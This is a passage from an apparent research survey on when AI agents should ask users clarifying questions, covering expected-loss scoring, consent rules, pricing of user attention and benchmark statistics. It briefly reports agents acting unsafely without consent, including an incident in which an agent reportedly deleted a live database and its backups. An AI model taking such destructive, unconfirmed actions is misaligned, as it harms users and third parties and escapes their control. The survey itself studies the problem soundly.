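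Testers choose these requests because they are dangerous, so the failure rates don't apply to everyday use. Li and colleagues kept only tasks that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed about two-thirds of the time. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) rates candidate instructions on how well they balance a safe reading against an unsafe one, and aims for ambiguity. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), seemingly harmless requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50–86% of tasks, depending on the model. Mistakes are more likely in these tests than in ordinary work, so asking a question is probably worth more in them too.

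### One scale, extra weight or a fixed rule

People disagree about whether harm and the user's time belong on one scale at all.

The best argument for using expected loss throughout is that it directs the user's attention to where it prevents the most harm. Suppose a rule requires consent for deletions but not for emails. The agent asks before deleting a folder that has a 0.01% chance of being needed, where a mistake would lose 300 minutes, so the question is worth 0.03 minutes. It sends an email without asking, although there is a 10% chance of a mistake that would lose 60 minutes, so it skips a question worth 6 minutes. Asking about the email instead would interrupt the user just as often and save almost 6 more minutes on average. Constant requests for consent also lose their effect. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts.

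The weakness of expected loss is that it relies on estimates of small probabilities. If a mistake would lose 3,000 minutes, a 0.1% chance of making it gives an expected loss of 3 minutes, and a 1% chance gives 30. If asking takes 10 minutes, the agent should act in the first case and ask in the second, but a model may have little basis for judging which probability is right.

Others would give rare disasters more weight than an average does. Suppose one agent loses 4 minutes on every run, while a second loses nothing on 999 runs out of 1,000 and 3,000 minutes on the other. The second has the lower average loss, at 3 minutes, but a user who dislikes risk may prefer the first. Averaging only each agent's worst 1% of runs reverses the ranking, with 4 minutes for the first and 300 for the second. However, someone has to decide what share of the worst runs to count, and testing takes a great many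 runs, because a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100.

The third position is that some actions always need consent, regardless of the score. Ji and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, having found that agents' caution hardly changed with the stakes. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread through a shared or live system. An agent that doesn't notice the stakes can't weigh them, but a rule enforced outside the model still works. Ji and colleagues recommend mandatory confirmation for irreversible or broad actions, with the operating system blocking the most dangerous ones if the agent doesn't cooperate. The case-writing instructions for *LPS-Bench* (2026) similarly require an agent to pause for confirmation when an unclear choice affects security or money.

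Harm to third parties strengthens the case for a rule. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company where an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them. Those businesses had not agreed to trade their data for the user's convenience. Expected loss can include their lost time, but a large enough saving for the user can still outweigh it. Li and colleagues argue that workplaces have virtually no tolerance for such mistakes, because a single breach may be impossible to undo.

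The user's consent isn't enough when an action could harm someone else, though, because the user may not know about that person or may not care. In the folder example, a rule requiring the user's consent would still let the agent delete the colleague's report if the user agreed. For harm to others, the rule has to specify whose consent is required.

A tester can build a fixed rule into a score by failing any run that takes a listed action without consent and deducting nothing for the questions the rule requires. All other questions can still lower the score. This seems the better approach for irreversible harm to others, where the loss is hardest to estimate and the agent interrupts one person to protect another. For mistakes that the user can repair in a few minutes, a rule mostly adds interruptions.

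### What Plaut and colleagues proved

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent making a long series of decisions, any of which could cause irreparable harm. At each step it can act alone or ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of getting through the whole series. Small risks add up quickly, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

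Their measure of regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Over $T$ steps it is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{mentor's action}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{agent's action})$$

where $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $\mu_t$ is the probability that an action avoids catastrophe there. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can transfer what it learns between similar situations. Using the mentor's action from one situation in another raises the risk by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two.

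Their first theorem is that an agent's worst-case expected regret approaches 1 if the share of steps on which it asks a question falls towards 0 as the number of steps grows. For any such agent, there are environments where the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so learning about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections and guesses wrongly in them about half the time, making roughly 450,000 mistakes. If the multiple in the similarity assumption is 1, each mistake carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after all of them the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe.

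The second theorem gives a positive result for cases where the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a family simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. The family must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with situations that aren't too concentrated in any one place. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of behaviour a family of rules can produce. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach 0 as the number of steps grows. The algorithm follows the rules that have best matched the mentor so far, and asks when a situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take.

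Later papers sometimes report only the first theorem. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites Plaut and colleagues as proving that agents must ask at a linear rate (on a constant share of steps) or risk catastrophe. That is true in the worst case, but the second theorem gives conditions under which the share can shrink to 0.

The share of steps on which the agent asks a question may shrink very slowly. If one number is enough to describe a situation, the upper bound on that share falls as $T^{-1/6}$, which is 10% after a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten numbers it falls as $T^{-1/42}$, which is still 72%. The algorithm may ask less in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent in a complicated environment will soon need little help.

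The algorithm also needs no loss table. Its guarantee holds for every set of risks that fits the similarity assumption. It asks because a situation is unfamiliar, regardless of how severe the possible harm is. This avoids having to estimate severity, but it means the agent asks questions in unfamiliar situations where little is at stake.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high rewards in environments where some actions have permanent effects. It requires the agent to do well on two separate objectives, regret and the number of questions, so it never assigns a penalty to a question.

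Both papers measure the agent's regret against its mentor, and the 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe. A user who would have deleted the colleague's report does not meet that standard, yet an agent that copied this user would have zero regret.

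## What does a question cost the user, and how is the price set?

A tester who has worked out that a question is worth 4 minutes still needs to compare that value with the burden the question places on the user. That burden has several parts, and most of them depend on what the user is doing when the question arrives.

### What a question takes from the user

Reading and answering a question is often the smallest part of its cost to the user. A user can answer "Do you want it deleted or archived?" in a few seconds, but "Which of these 40 files are still current?" could take half an hour because the user has to open the files to find out.

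The question may also interrupt the user's other work. Psychologists measure part of this disruption by interrupting people during a computer task and timing the gap between the end of the interruption and their next action on the original task, called the resumption lag. The lag leaves out the slower return to full concentration and any mistakes made during it, so it is a lower limit on the total disruption.

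A question delays the agent's task until the user answers, but this delay is easy to overcount. If the user answers after a two-hour meeting and doesn't need the folder cleared until tomorrow, the delay does them no harm. If a colleague needs the disk space within the hour, the delay may matter more than everything else about the question combined.

Questions also use up patience and trust. A user who has already answered nine questions may approve the tenth without reading it. By then a question has a higher price, and it is worth less because the reply is less reliable. In the folder example, a reply that is right less than 93.75% of the time is worth nothing.

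Several questions sent in one message interrupt the user only once. Suppose each answer takes half a minute and each interruption takes another 5 minutes from the user's other work. Three questions sent separately then take 16.5 minutes, while three in one message take 6.5. A score that subtracts a fixed amount per question gives an agent no credit for grouping its questions.

### A constant price and its unit

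Most tests apply the same penalty to every question. The experimenter chooses the penalty, which makes the score easy to calculate and lets everyone compare agents on the same terms, but the size of the penalty isn't evidence of what users would tolerate.

A constant price also shows how expensive a question is only when it is reported with the prize for a right answer. Dong and colleagues charge the same price per question in their animal game, where the prize is 1, and their diagnosis task, where it is 10. A price of 0.05 is 5% of the first prize and 0.5% of the second. A question that raises the chance of a right answer by 3 percentage points is worth 0.03 in the animal game and 0.3 in the diagnosis task, so at that price the agent should ask it only in the diagnosis task.

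*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) states its prices in units of one robot retry, which makes them easier to interpret.

### Minutes, wages and what users would pay

If the question and the mistake both take up the user's time, the agent can compare them in minutes. If the mistake costs money, it needs to convert them to a common unit. Suppose an agent is 95% sure which flight the user wants, and a wrong booking has an $80 cancellation fee. A perfect answer is worth $4, which is 5% of $80. If answering takes the user 3 minutes, the question costs $1.50 for someone paid $30 an hour and $6 for someone paid $120 an hour, so the agent should ask the first person and book without asking the second.

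Pricing a user's time at their wage is defensible for an employer who pays for both the time and the mistakes. The wage is a doubtful measure of the burden on a person, since it treats interrupting low-paid people as less serious. It also values all of a person's minutes equally, though losing a minute of deep concentration is worse than losing a minute of a coffee break.

A tester could instead ask users what they would pay to avoid an interruption. The amount can cover irritation and lost concentration, which a stopwatch can't measure. But the question is hypothetical and involves small sums, and people's answers depend on how much money they have. Stated amounts are probably better for ranking one person's interruptions than for comparing people.

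### Answering times in search

Some measurements of the time a question takes come from conversational search, in which a system can ask what the user is looking for before or after showing results. Aliannejadi, Kanoulas and colleagues (2021) timed 81 crowd workers in *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search*. Giving feedback, by answering a clarifying question or picking a suggested query, took 8.3 seconds on average, compared with 29.3 seconds for writing a query, 17 seconds for judging a full web page and 6.3 seconds for judging a result's short summary.

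They then used these times in more than 12 million simulated search sessions on 49 topics. The table gives the average number of seconds a simulated user needed to find one, five or nine relevant results with each strategy at its best settings.

| Strategy | One result | Five results | Nine results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 96 | 338 | 791 |
| Clarifying questions before results | 89 | 209 | 407 |
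| Clarifying questions after results | 123 | 409 | 842 |

Clarifying questions halve the search time for someone who needs nine results but hardly help someone who needs one. When the system asks them after showing results, the search takes longer than it would without any questions.

To find nine results, the best strategy had the user write two queries and answer five questions after each. Each answer takes 8.3 seconds and the whole search is 384 seconds shorter, so each of the ten answers could take about 38 seconds longer, or 47 seconds in all, before the advantage disappeared. The crowd workers were already searching when the questions came, so the 8.3 seconds doesn't include time lost to interrupting other work. With that time added, a question from an agent working in the background could easily take more than 47 seconds.

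Whether a question is worth asking depends as much on the user's alternatives as on the question itself. When Aliannejadi and colleagues made queries easier to write, clarifying first was worthwhile only for users who looked at fewer than two results per query, and other users did better by trying another query. When they doubled the time feedback takes, showing suggestions after the results quickly lost its advantage and eventually did worse than no feedback.

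Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022), in *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, put the same trade-off into equations. Suppose a user writes $Q$ queries, answers $F$ clarifying questions per query and looks at $A$ results per query. If the questions come before the results, the user's gain and cost are

$$\text{gain} = Q^{\alpha + \gamma F} A^{\beta}, \qquad \text{cost} = Q\,(C_q + F\,C_f + A\,C_a)$$

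where $C_q$, $C_f$ and $C_a$ are the costs of a query, an answer and looking at a result. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are below 1, so each extra query or result adds less than the one before. Each clarifying question makes queries more productive by adding $\gamma$ to the exponent. The user wants to reach a given gain at the lowest cost.

In this model, the system should ask more when queries take a lot of effort to write and less when questions take a lot of effort to answer. Better questions can also reduce the number the system needs to ask, because once an answer has fixed the query, another question only adds time. Questions that barely improve the query aren't worth asking.

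In this model, clarifying questions add nothing to the gain when the user writes a single query, however good the questions are, because $Q$ is then 1, and 1 to any power is 1. That can't be right for a request to an agent, where one well-clarified instruction is the ideal. Azzopardi and colleagues avoid this in their other model, for questions asked after results, by multiplying the gain by $(1 + F)^{\gamma}$. In that model, the user has to answer each question and then look through a new set of results. The researchers estimated none of the exponents, and the equations describe an average session, so neither model can be used to set the cost of a particular question.

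### The moment of asking

The same question costs the user more at some moments than at others. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies this in LookOut, a program that read a Microsoft Outlook user's email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. LookOut did nothing, asked, or went ahead, depending on that probability and the expected costs and benefits.

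Horvitz rates each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wanted it and 0.2 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0 if the user wanted the calendar and 1 if not. If the program can't ask, it should open the calendar when the probability that the user wants it is above 44%. That threshold is the harm of opening an unwanted calendar (1 − 0.2 = 0.8) divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of opening a wanted one (1 − 0 = 1).

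Suppose the program can now ask the user, the reply is always right, and each question has a price of 0.1. Asking is then worth 0.9 whatever the user wants. The program should do nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is below 10%, act when it is above 87.5%, and ask in between. At a price of 0.3, asking is best only between 30% and 62.5%, and above 0.44 it is never best. Raising the price narrows the range from both ends, so the last questions to be dropped are those where the program is least sure whether to act.

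The way a program asks also affects how much a question burdens the user. If the user ignored LookOut's question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then apologised and disappeared. The user could dismiss a needless question by doing nothing. The same question is a greater burden if the agent stops all work until someone replies.

Horvitz argued that programs should model the user's attention and consider deferring an action until it would distract less. His later paper with Johnson Apacible, *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption*, introduces methods for learning the expected cost of an interruption from data, and a set of recording and modelling tools named the Interruption Workbench. The expected cost is an average over what the user might be doing, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user is doing light work,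 where an interruption costs 1 minute, and a 30% chance that they are concentrating, where it costs 10. The expected cost is 3.7 minutes, so the folder question, worth 4 minutes, is narrowly worth asking. If the chances are even, the expected cost is 5.5 minutes and the agent should archive the folder without asking.

This method comes closest to measuring the interruption to a person's work. It requires software that watches the user closely enough to guess what they are doing, and many people would refuse it.

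A cruder method bases the cost of a question only on the time since the last one. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the cost is highest just after the robot asks a question, then falls in a straight line to a minimum. If it fell from 10 minutes to 2 over a 20-minute interval, a second question after 5 minutes would cost 8 minutes. This discourages a run of questions, but it also penalises asking two related questions together, which is often easier for the user. The robot weighs the cost against the information it expects to gain about the person's goal, so somebody has to decide how much information an interruption is worth, and that can't be worked out from the user's time.

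### Several agents sharing one person

People now run several agents at once, and a question from one can hold up the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) derives part of a question's price from this competition between agents.

In one model, each agent has one task and lacks one fact needed to finish it. In each period, an agent can search old records for the fact, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can do any of these while a question is pending. The person is available in each period with a fixed probability and can then answer one question. If an agent finds the fact before the person gets to its question, it withdraws the question.

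The aim is to minimise the expected total of four charges:

$$hH + \sum_i \left( d_i T_i + s_i S_i + n_i Q_i \right)$$

Task $i$ costs $d_i$ for each of the $T_i$ periods until it is finished, and $s_i$ for each of its $S_i$ searches. Notifying the person costs $n_i$ for each of the $Q_i$ questions submitted, and each of the $H$ answers the person gives costs $h$. A withdrawn question costs only $n_i$.

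Separate charges lead to different behaviour. In one example with a single agent, there is a 60% chance that the fact is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The agent should ask at once if the charge for notifying the person is at most 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Once the agent has asked, the notification charge no longer matters, and it should keep searching whenever the person is unavailable, until five searches have failed.

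An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can work while it waits for the answer, whereas searching would take time from that work. In another example, the best policy for an agent given one unit of other work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. An agent that asks more often can therefore be better, even when its questions are penalized.

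### Why no agent-by-agent ranking works

Wang and colleagues prove that no priority based only on a question's own task is always optimal for choosing which question in the queue the person should answer next. Their example has three tasks. Task A is urgent, costing 4 per period, and a search would find its fact with probability 75%. Task B costs 1 per period, and a search would succeed with probability 10%. Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the person knows the fact. The person is always available, a search costs 0.01, and notifying and answering cost 0.05 each. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice of first question, assuming every later decision is optimal.

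| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B in the queue, the person should answer A first, because leaving the urgent task to an uncertain search is slightly worse than making B wait. Adding C makes it better to answer B first, even though A and B haven't changed. If the person answers A first, there is a 90% chance that both B and C will still need them. If they answer B first while A's agent searches, there is a 75% chance that only C will. A priority calculated from each task alone can't account for this change, because it would rank A and B the same way with or without C.

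Wang and colleagues set a price on the person's attention for each pair of tasks. The price is the expected cost when the two tasks share one person minus the expected cost when each has its own. If only the person can supply the facts and no other work remains, the price is the smaller delay cost per period times the average wait for the person. For example, if the person is available half the time and delaying the tasks costs 4 and 1 per period, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. Their policy estimates the future cost of any situation by adding the costs of the individual tasks and the prices of all the pairs. In each period it chooses the actions with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost.

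On 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks, small enough to calculate the optimum exactly, the policy cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average and 1.87% more in the worst case. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than having each agent search once before asking, and 31% less than having agents ask in random order.

The pairwise prices account for less than half of that saving. A version that priced each task correctly but ignored the competition was only 1.24% above the optimum on average, though 21% above it in the worst case. The competition matters more as the queue grows, and with 48 tasks, pricing it saved 12.1%.

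In another test, a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carried out procurement tasks in groups of four, with a scripted person answering. When the cost of searching was high and the person was available in a quarter of periods, the policy's average cost was 40.3, against 46.6 for always asking. At the same search cost, both averaged 13.4 when the person was always available. Each setting had only ten groups of tasks and the savings varied widely, so the test is more a check that the method works with real agents than a measurement of how much it saves.

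The analysis makes the strong assumptions that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that the agents know the probabilities of finding a fact and of reaching the person. When Wang and colleagues gave the policy wrong probabilities, its average gap stayed below 1% but its worst gap rose to about 10%. When its estimate of the person's availability was too low, the version that ignored competition did better.

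The agents also can't act on a guess, so the model includes no loss from a wrong action, and a question is valuable only because it lets them finish sooner. In the folder example, avoiding such a loss is the main reason to ask. The charges for notifying and answering are constants that Wang and colleagues picked, 0.1 and 0.5 in the main tests. Their method can justify raising the price of a question when others are waiting, but it can't determine the starting price.

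### Charging for information

*Ask When It Pays* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does not base the price of a question on the user's time. Its agent searches a simulated building for one particular object, such as a laptop, among others of the same type. The agent can ask what the object looks like, which room it is in, which route to take, or whether an object in view is the right one.

To set the prices, they had a small language model label 18,385 navigation instructions, dialogues and object descriptions from existing datasets. For each clue in a text, such as a colour or a turn to the left, the model rated how important it was and how much it reduced uncertainty, and ranked the clues. Zhao and colleagues combined these ratings into a score for each type of question and rescaled the scores into prices: 0.240 for a route question, 0.182 for appearance, 0.162 for the room and 0.103 for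 confirmation. A failed run scores 0, and a successful one scores

$$\exp\left(-\sum \text{prices of the questions asked}\right)$$

One route question reduces the score for a success from 1 to 0.79. One question of each type reduces it to 0.50.

Zhao and colleagues set a higher price on questions that reveal more, because they want to measure how well the agent navigates by itself and treat a revealing answer as outside help. This suits their purpose, since an agent could otherwise succeed by asking for directions at every corner. But the price doesn't measure the burden on a user, who may find it as easy to say "left at the kitchen" as to confirm a laptop. It also works against value-of-information scoring, where a more useful answer is a reason to ask. If prices rose in proportion to value, every question would look equally worthwhile.

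The dataset determines the order and relative spacing of the prices, but Zhao and colleagues chose the range to which they rescaled them. Their agent, TANDEM, reached the target in 35.3% of runs, asked 3.57 questions per run and had a weighted score of 21.4%. A version that asked nothing succeeded in 20.0% of runs. Under the formula, its weighted score should also be 20.0%, but they report 14.2%. That version received a full description of the object at the start, and the formula gives 14.2% if the description counts as one appearance question and one room question. Without that deduction, asking improves the score by only 1.4 points, and raising all the prices by about an eighth would eliminate the advantage.

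### Results over a range of prices

None of these methods produces a price that everyone would accept, so it is better to report how the results change with the price. This is easy when the score is the success rate minus a constant price per question, because each agent's score is then a straight line that starts at its success rate and falls by its average number of questions for every unit of price.

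The table does this with Zhao and colleagues' figures, replacing their four prices with a single one. It includes two versions of GTA, an earlier navigation agent, one with unlimited questions and one with the same question rules as TANDEM. A success earns 100 points, and the last four columns give the average score per run at each price.

| Agent | Questions per run | Price 0 | Price 1 | Price 2 | Price 5 |
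|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANDEM with questions | 3.57 | 35.3 | 31.7 | 28.2 | 17.5 |
| TANDEM without questions | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GTA, asking freely | 8.25 | 26.7 | 18.5 | 10.2 | −14.6 |
| GTA, limited questions | 3.44 | 26.0 | 22.6 | 19.1 | 8.8 |

The break-even price of a question, at which two agents score the same, is the difference in their success rates divided by the difference in the number of questions they ask. For the two versions of GTA, it is 0.15 percentage points per question. Anyone who thinks a question costs more than that should prefer the limited version, so there is little need to settle the exact price. For TANDEM with and without questions, the break-even price is 4.3 points. People could reasonably disagree about whether a question costs more than that, and a score at a single price would hide the disagreement.

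Estimating the parts of a question's price can help to set a range for the total. In the folder example, the lowest plausible price might be 10 seconds, for a user who is at the keyboard with nothing else to do, and the highest 15 minutes, for one concentrating on something else. If the agent can only delete the folder, its question is worth 60 minutes, so it should ask at any price in that range. If it can archive the folder, the question is worth 4 minutes and the decision depends on the user's situation. Measuring the price more carefully is worthwhile only in the second case.

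Medical statistics has a close parallel in decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. A test that predicts cancer leads to some needed biopsies and some needless ones, and doctors and patients disagree about how many needless biopsies are acceptable to find one cancer. The method expresses this preference as a threshold $t$, the probability of cancer at which a patient would just choose a biopsy. The net benefit of the test for $n$ patients is

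$$\frac{\text{needed biopsies}}{n} - \frac{\text{needless biopsies}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a threshold of 10%, one needed biopsy outweighs nine needless ones. Analysts plot the net benefit over a range of thresholds and compare it with giving everyone a biopsy and giving no one a biopsy.

The same formula works for questions. Suppose a mistake costs $L$, a question costs $c$, and the answer is always right. A needed question then saves $L - c$, and a needless one wastes $c$. Dividing both by $L - c$ gives the formula above with $t = c/L$, the probability of error at which an agent should start asking.

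Suppose an agent's best guess would be wrong in 30 tasks out of 100, and it asks in 25 of those and in 20 of the other 70. An agent that always asks does better when a question costs less than 9% of a mistake, and one that never asks does better when a question costs more than 56%. The first agent is best between those figures. If a mistake wastes 30 minutes, that means it is best when a question takes about 3 to 17 minutes of the user's time.

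Decision curves treat all mistakes as equally bad and allow one question per task. If agents ask several questions, or some mistakes are much worse than others, a tester has to recalculate the score from the loss table at each price. Either way, the tester should fix the range of prices before seeing the results, because a wide enough range usually contains some price at which a favoured agent wins.

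## How is a question's worth measured in an agent's runs?

Calculating a question's value requires probabilities and a loss table, and testers of real agents seldom have either. They see what the agent did and how the task ended, and the outcome depends partly on luck.

### Credit before and after the answer

A tester can credit a question with its expected value before the user answers, or with the difference it made once the answer is known. In the version of the folder example where the agent's only option without asking is to delete, suppose the question takes 1 minute of the user's time and the reply is always right. Before the reply, the question is worth 60 minutes. Afterwards, it has saved 300 minutes if the user wanted the folder archived and nothing if the user wanted it deleted.

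In the 80% of runs where the user wanted the folder deleted anyway, an agent that asks ends up 1 minute worse off than one that deletes it at once, so the reckless agent appears to have decided better. Even over ten runs, there is an 11% chance that the user never wants the folder archived, in which case the reckless agent wins the whole comparison.

The average saving approaches 60 minutes slowly as the number of runs grows. The savings have a standard deviation of 120 minutes, so an average over 10 runs has a standard error (its typical distance from the true average) of 38 minutes. Reducing that to 10 minutes takes 144 runs.

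Repeating a single task doesn't give a question's average worth, because a test usually fixes one hidden meaning per task. If the tester decides that the user wants the folder archived, the question saves 300 minutes in every run. The average has to cover many tasks, with the less likely meanings as common among them as in real requests. A test made up of requests where the obvious reading is wrong will overstate what questions are worth.

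Credit calculated in advance doesn't depend on luck, but it will be too low for an overconfident model's questions. Measuring credit from the results of runs avoids this bias at the expense of more noise.

### The same tasks with and without questions

The simplest measurement is to run an agent on the same unclear tasks with and without a way to ask questions, then subtract one score from the other. The difference is the combined effect of all the agent's questions.

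The second set of runs is needed because an agent may ask more on tasks that are harder to begin with. Comparing the runs in which it happened to ask with those in which it didn't can therefore make asking look less useful than it is. Comparing different models has a similar problem. In Gulati and colleagues' 300 runs on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs and succeeded in 3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% and succeeded in 11%. The models differ in much besides their questions, so these figures don't show that asking did harm.

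Even a comparison of runs with and without questions can change more than the ability to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a retitled version of the bug-report study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, reports that the models never asked questions unless explicitly prompted to, so the runs with questions also had different instructions. The simulated user knew everything in the original report and also which files needed changing, so some of the gain from asking may come from information that even the complete report didn't contain.

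### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs without questions and in 60 of 100 with them. The standard error of a success rate $p$ over $n$ runs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 5.0 percentage points for the first rate and 4.9 for the second. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{5.0^2 + 4.9^2} \approx 7.0$$

The 10-point gain is about 1.4 standard errors. If questions made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gain at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 385 runs with questions and 385 without. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many runs.

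*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an agent's score varies when the same test is repeated. Six agents each attempted 500 software bugs ten times at each of two settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of ten identical attempts at the full set differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied with the model's temperature set to 0, which makes it always choose the most likely next piece of text. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between attempts, which is typical of these results, reliably detecting a 2-point gain would take about 9 attempts at all 500 tasks per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain would take 36.

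They also found that two runs of the same agent on the same task usually diverge within the first few percent of the text. A tester therefore can't compare one run with a question to one without and attribute the difference to the question, because the runs would have diverged anyway. A better test would save the state of the task when the agent asks, then continue from there many times with the answer and many times without it.

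### Supplying the missing fact at a chosen moment

An agent may ask a poor question or ask too late, so its results reflect both the value of the information and the agent's skill at getting it. Gulati and colleagues separated the two in a study published in May 2026. They switched off the agent's ability to ask and supplied the missing fact partway through the task, in a message written as if the user had just remembered it. The rise in success estimates the value of a perfect question at that moment, before subtracting the burden of asking it.

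The experiment used 84 unclear versions of tasks from the collection by Pu and colleagues: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software repairs. Agents attempted each task under seven conditions: with the complete request, with the unclear request and no help, and with the unclear request and the missing fact supplied 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. These are percentages of the average number of actions the same model took with the complete request. Three models did all the tasks and a fourth did only MCP-Atlas, with three runs per task in each condition, for a total of 6,048 runs.

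The table shows some of the results, given as the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds. A missing goal is an unclear deliverable, such as the file format the user wants. A missing input is an unnamed data source, and a missing constraint is an unstated rule or limit.

| Missing fact | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
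| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learn the goal early recover almost everything lost to the unclear request, but agents that learn it halfway through recover very little. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet. Without clarification, all three models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When the agents learned at the halfway point that the user wanted CSV, two of the three had to discard three to five actions, and by the 90% point all of them had already finished in the wrong format. The value of learning a missing input falls more slowly, because an agent that doesn't know which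 table holds the customer records, for example, can often find it by searching the database.

Those tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means after the first or second action. On SWE-Bench Pro, where tasks can take up to 121 actions, late information kept much of its value. Learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised the score from 0.46 to 0.71, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code it has already written.

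Gulati and colleagues' figures don't support their main claim, that supplying any kind of fact after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never supplying it. On SWE-Bench Pro, late goals, inputs and constraints all helped. The clearest case of harm is late inputs on MCP-Atlas, where the agent scored 0.25 with them and 0.33 without, a difference of about two of 28 combinations of task and model. Some results rest on even fewer combinations, and in several the agent did better with a fact supplied partway through than with the complete request, which is probably noise. It is safer to conclude that a question's worth depends on the kind of fact and the stage of the task, and that how fast it falls depends on the kind of work.

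A flat row can also mean that the test is too hard to measure anything. On TheAgentCompany, agents failed every task with a missing constraint even when they had the complete request, so no question could have helped them. The MCP-Atlas constraint row has the same problem to a lesser degree.

The measure of success matters too, because a user normally gets one run rather than the best of three. If every task had the same chance of success, the best-of-three rise from 0.40 to 0.78 for an early goal would correspond to a rise from about 16% to 40% in a single run, a gain of 24 points instead of 38. Bjarnason and colleagues treat the chance of at least one success in several attempts as an optimistic bound. One of their agents solved 34.4% of bugs in a single attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five, and 15.5% in all five.

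Gulati and colleagues explain the pattern by how far the agent has committed itself. If $C(t)$ is the share of the actions taken by time $t$ that depended on the missing fact, they propose that

$$V(t) \le V(0) \times (1 - C(t))$$

where $V(t)$ is the value of learning the fact at time $t$. The idea is sensible but the formula is too strict. If an agent has taken one action and that action depended on the goal, then $C = 1$ and learning the goal should be worth nothing, although the agent could simply redo the action. The share of work that the agent can't redo would be a better measure, and in the folder example a single deletion would raise it to 1. Gulati and colleagues didn't measure $C$, so the experiment doesn't test the formula directly.

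On TheAgentCompany, wasted work was measured as the share of actions that an agent with the complete request would not have taken. This share rose from 0% when the missing fact arrived 10% of the way through the run to 21.7% when it arrived 90% of the way through. Some of those actions were useful exploration, so the figures are upper limits, but a late answer can waste time even when the task succeeds.

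In the 300 runs where agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first asked at 50%. Judging by the MCP-Atlas results, that is too late to ask about goals, but all 300 runs were on TheAgentCompany, where the timing of goal information made no measurable difference.

Measurements like these can also guide training. *Asking What Matters* (2026) estimates how much different kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks and uses the results to decide which questions to reward.

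### The change in a model's probability for the true goal

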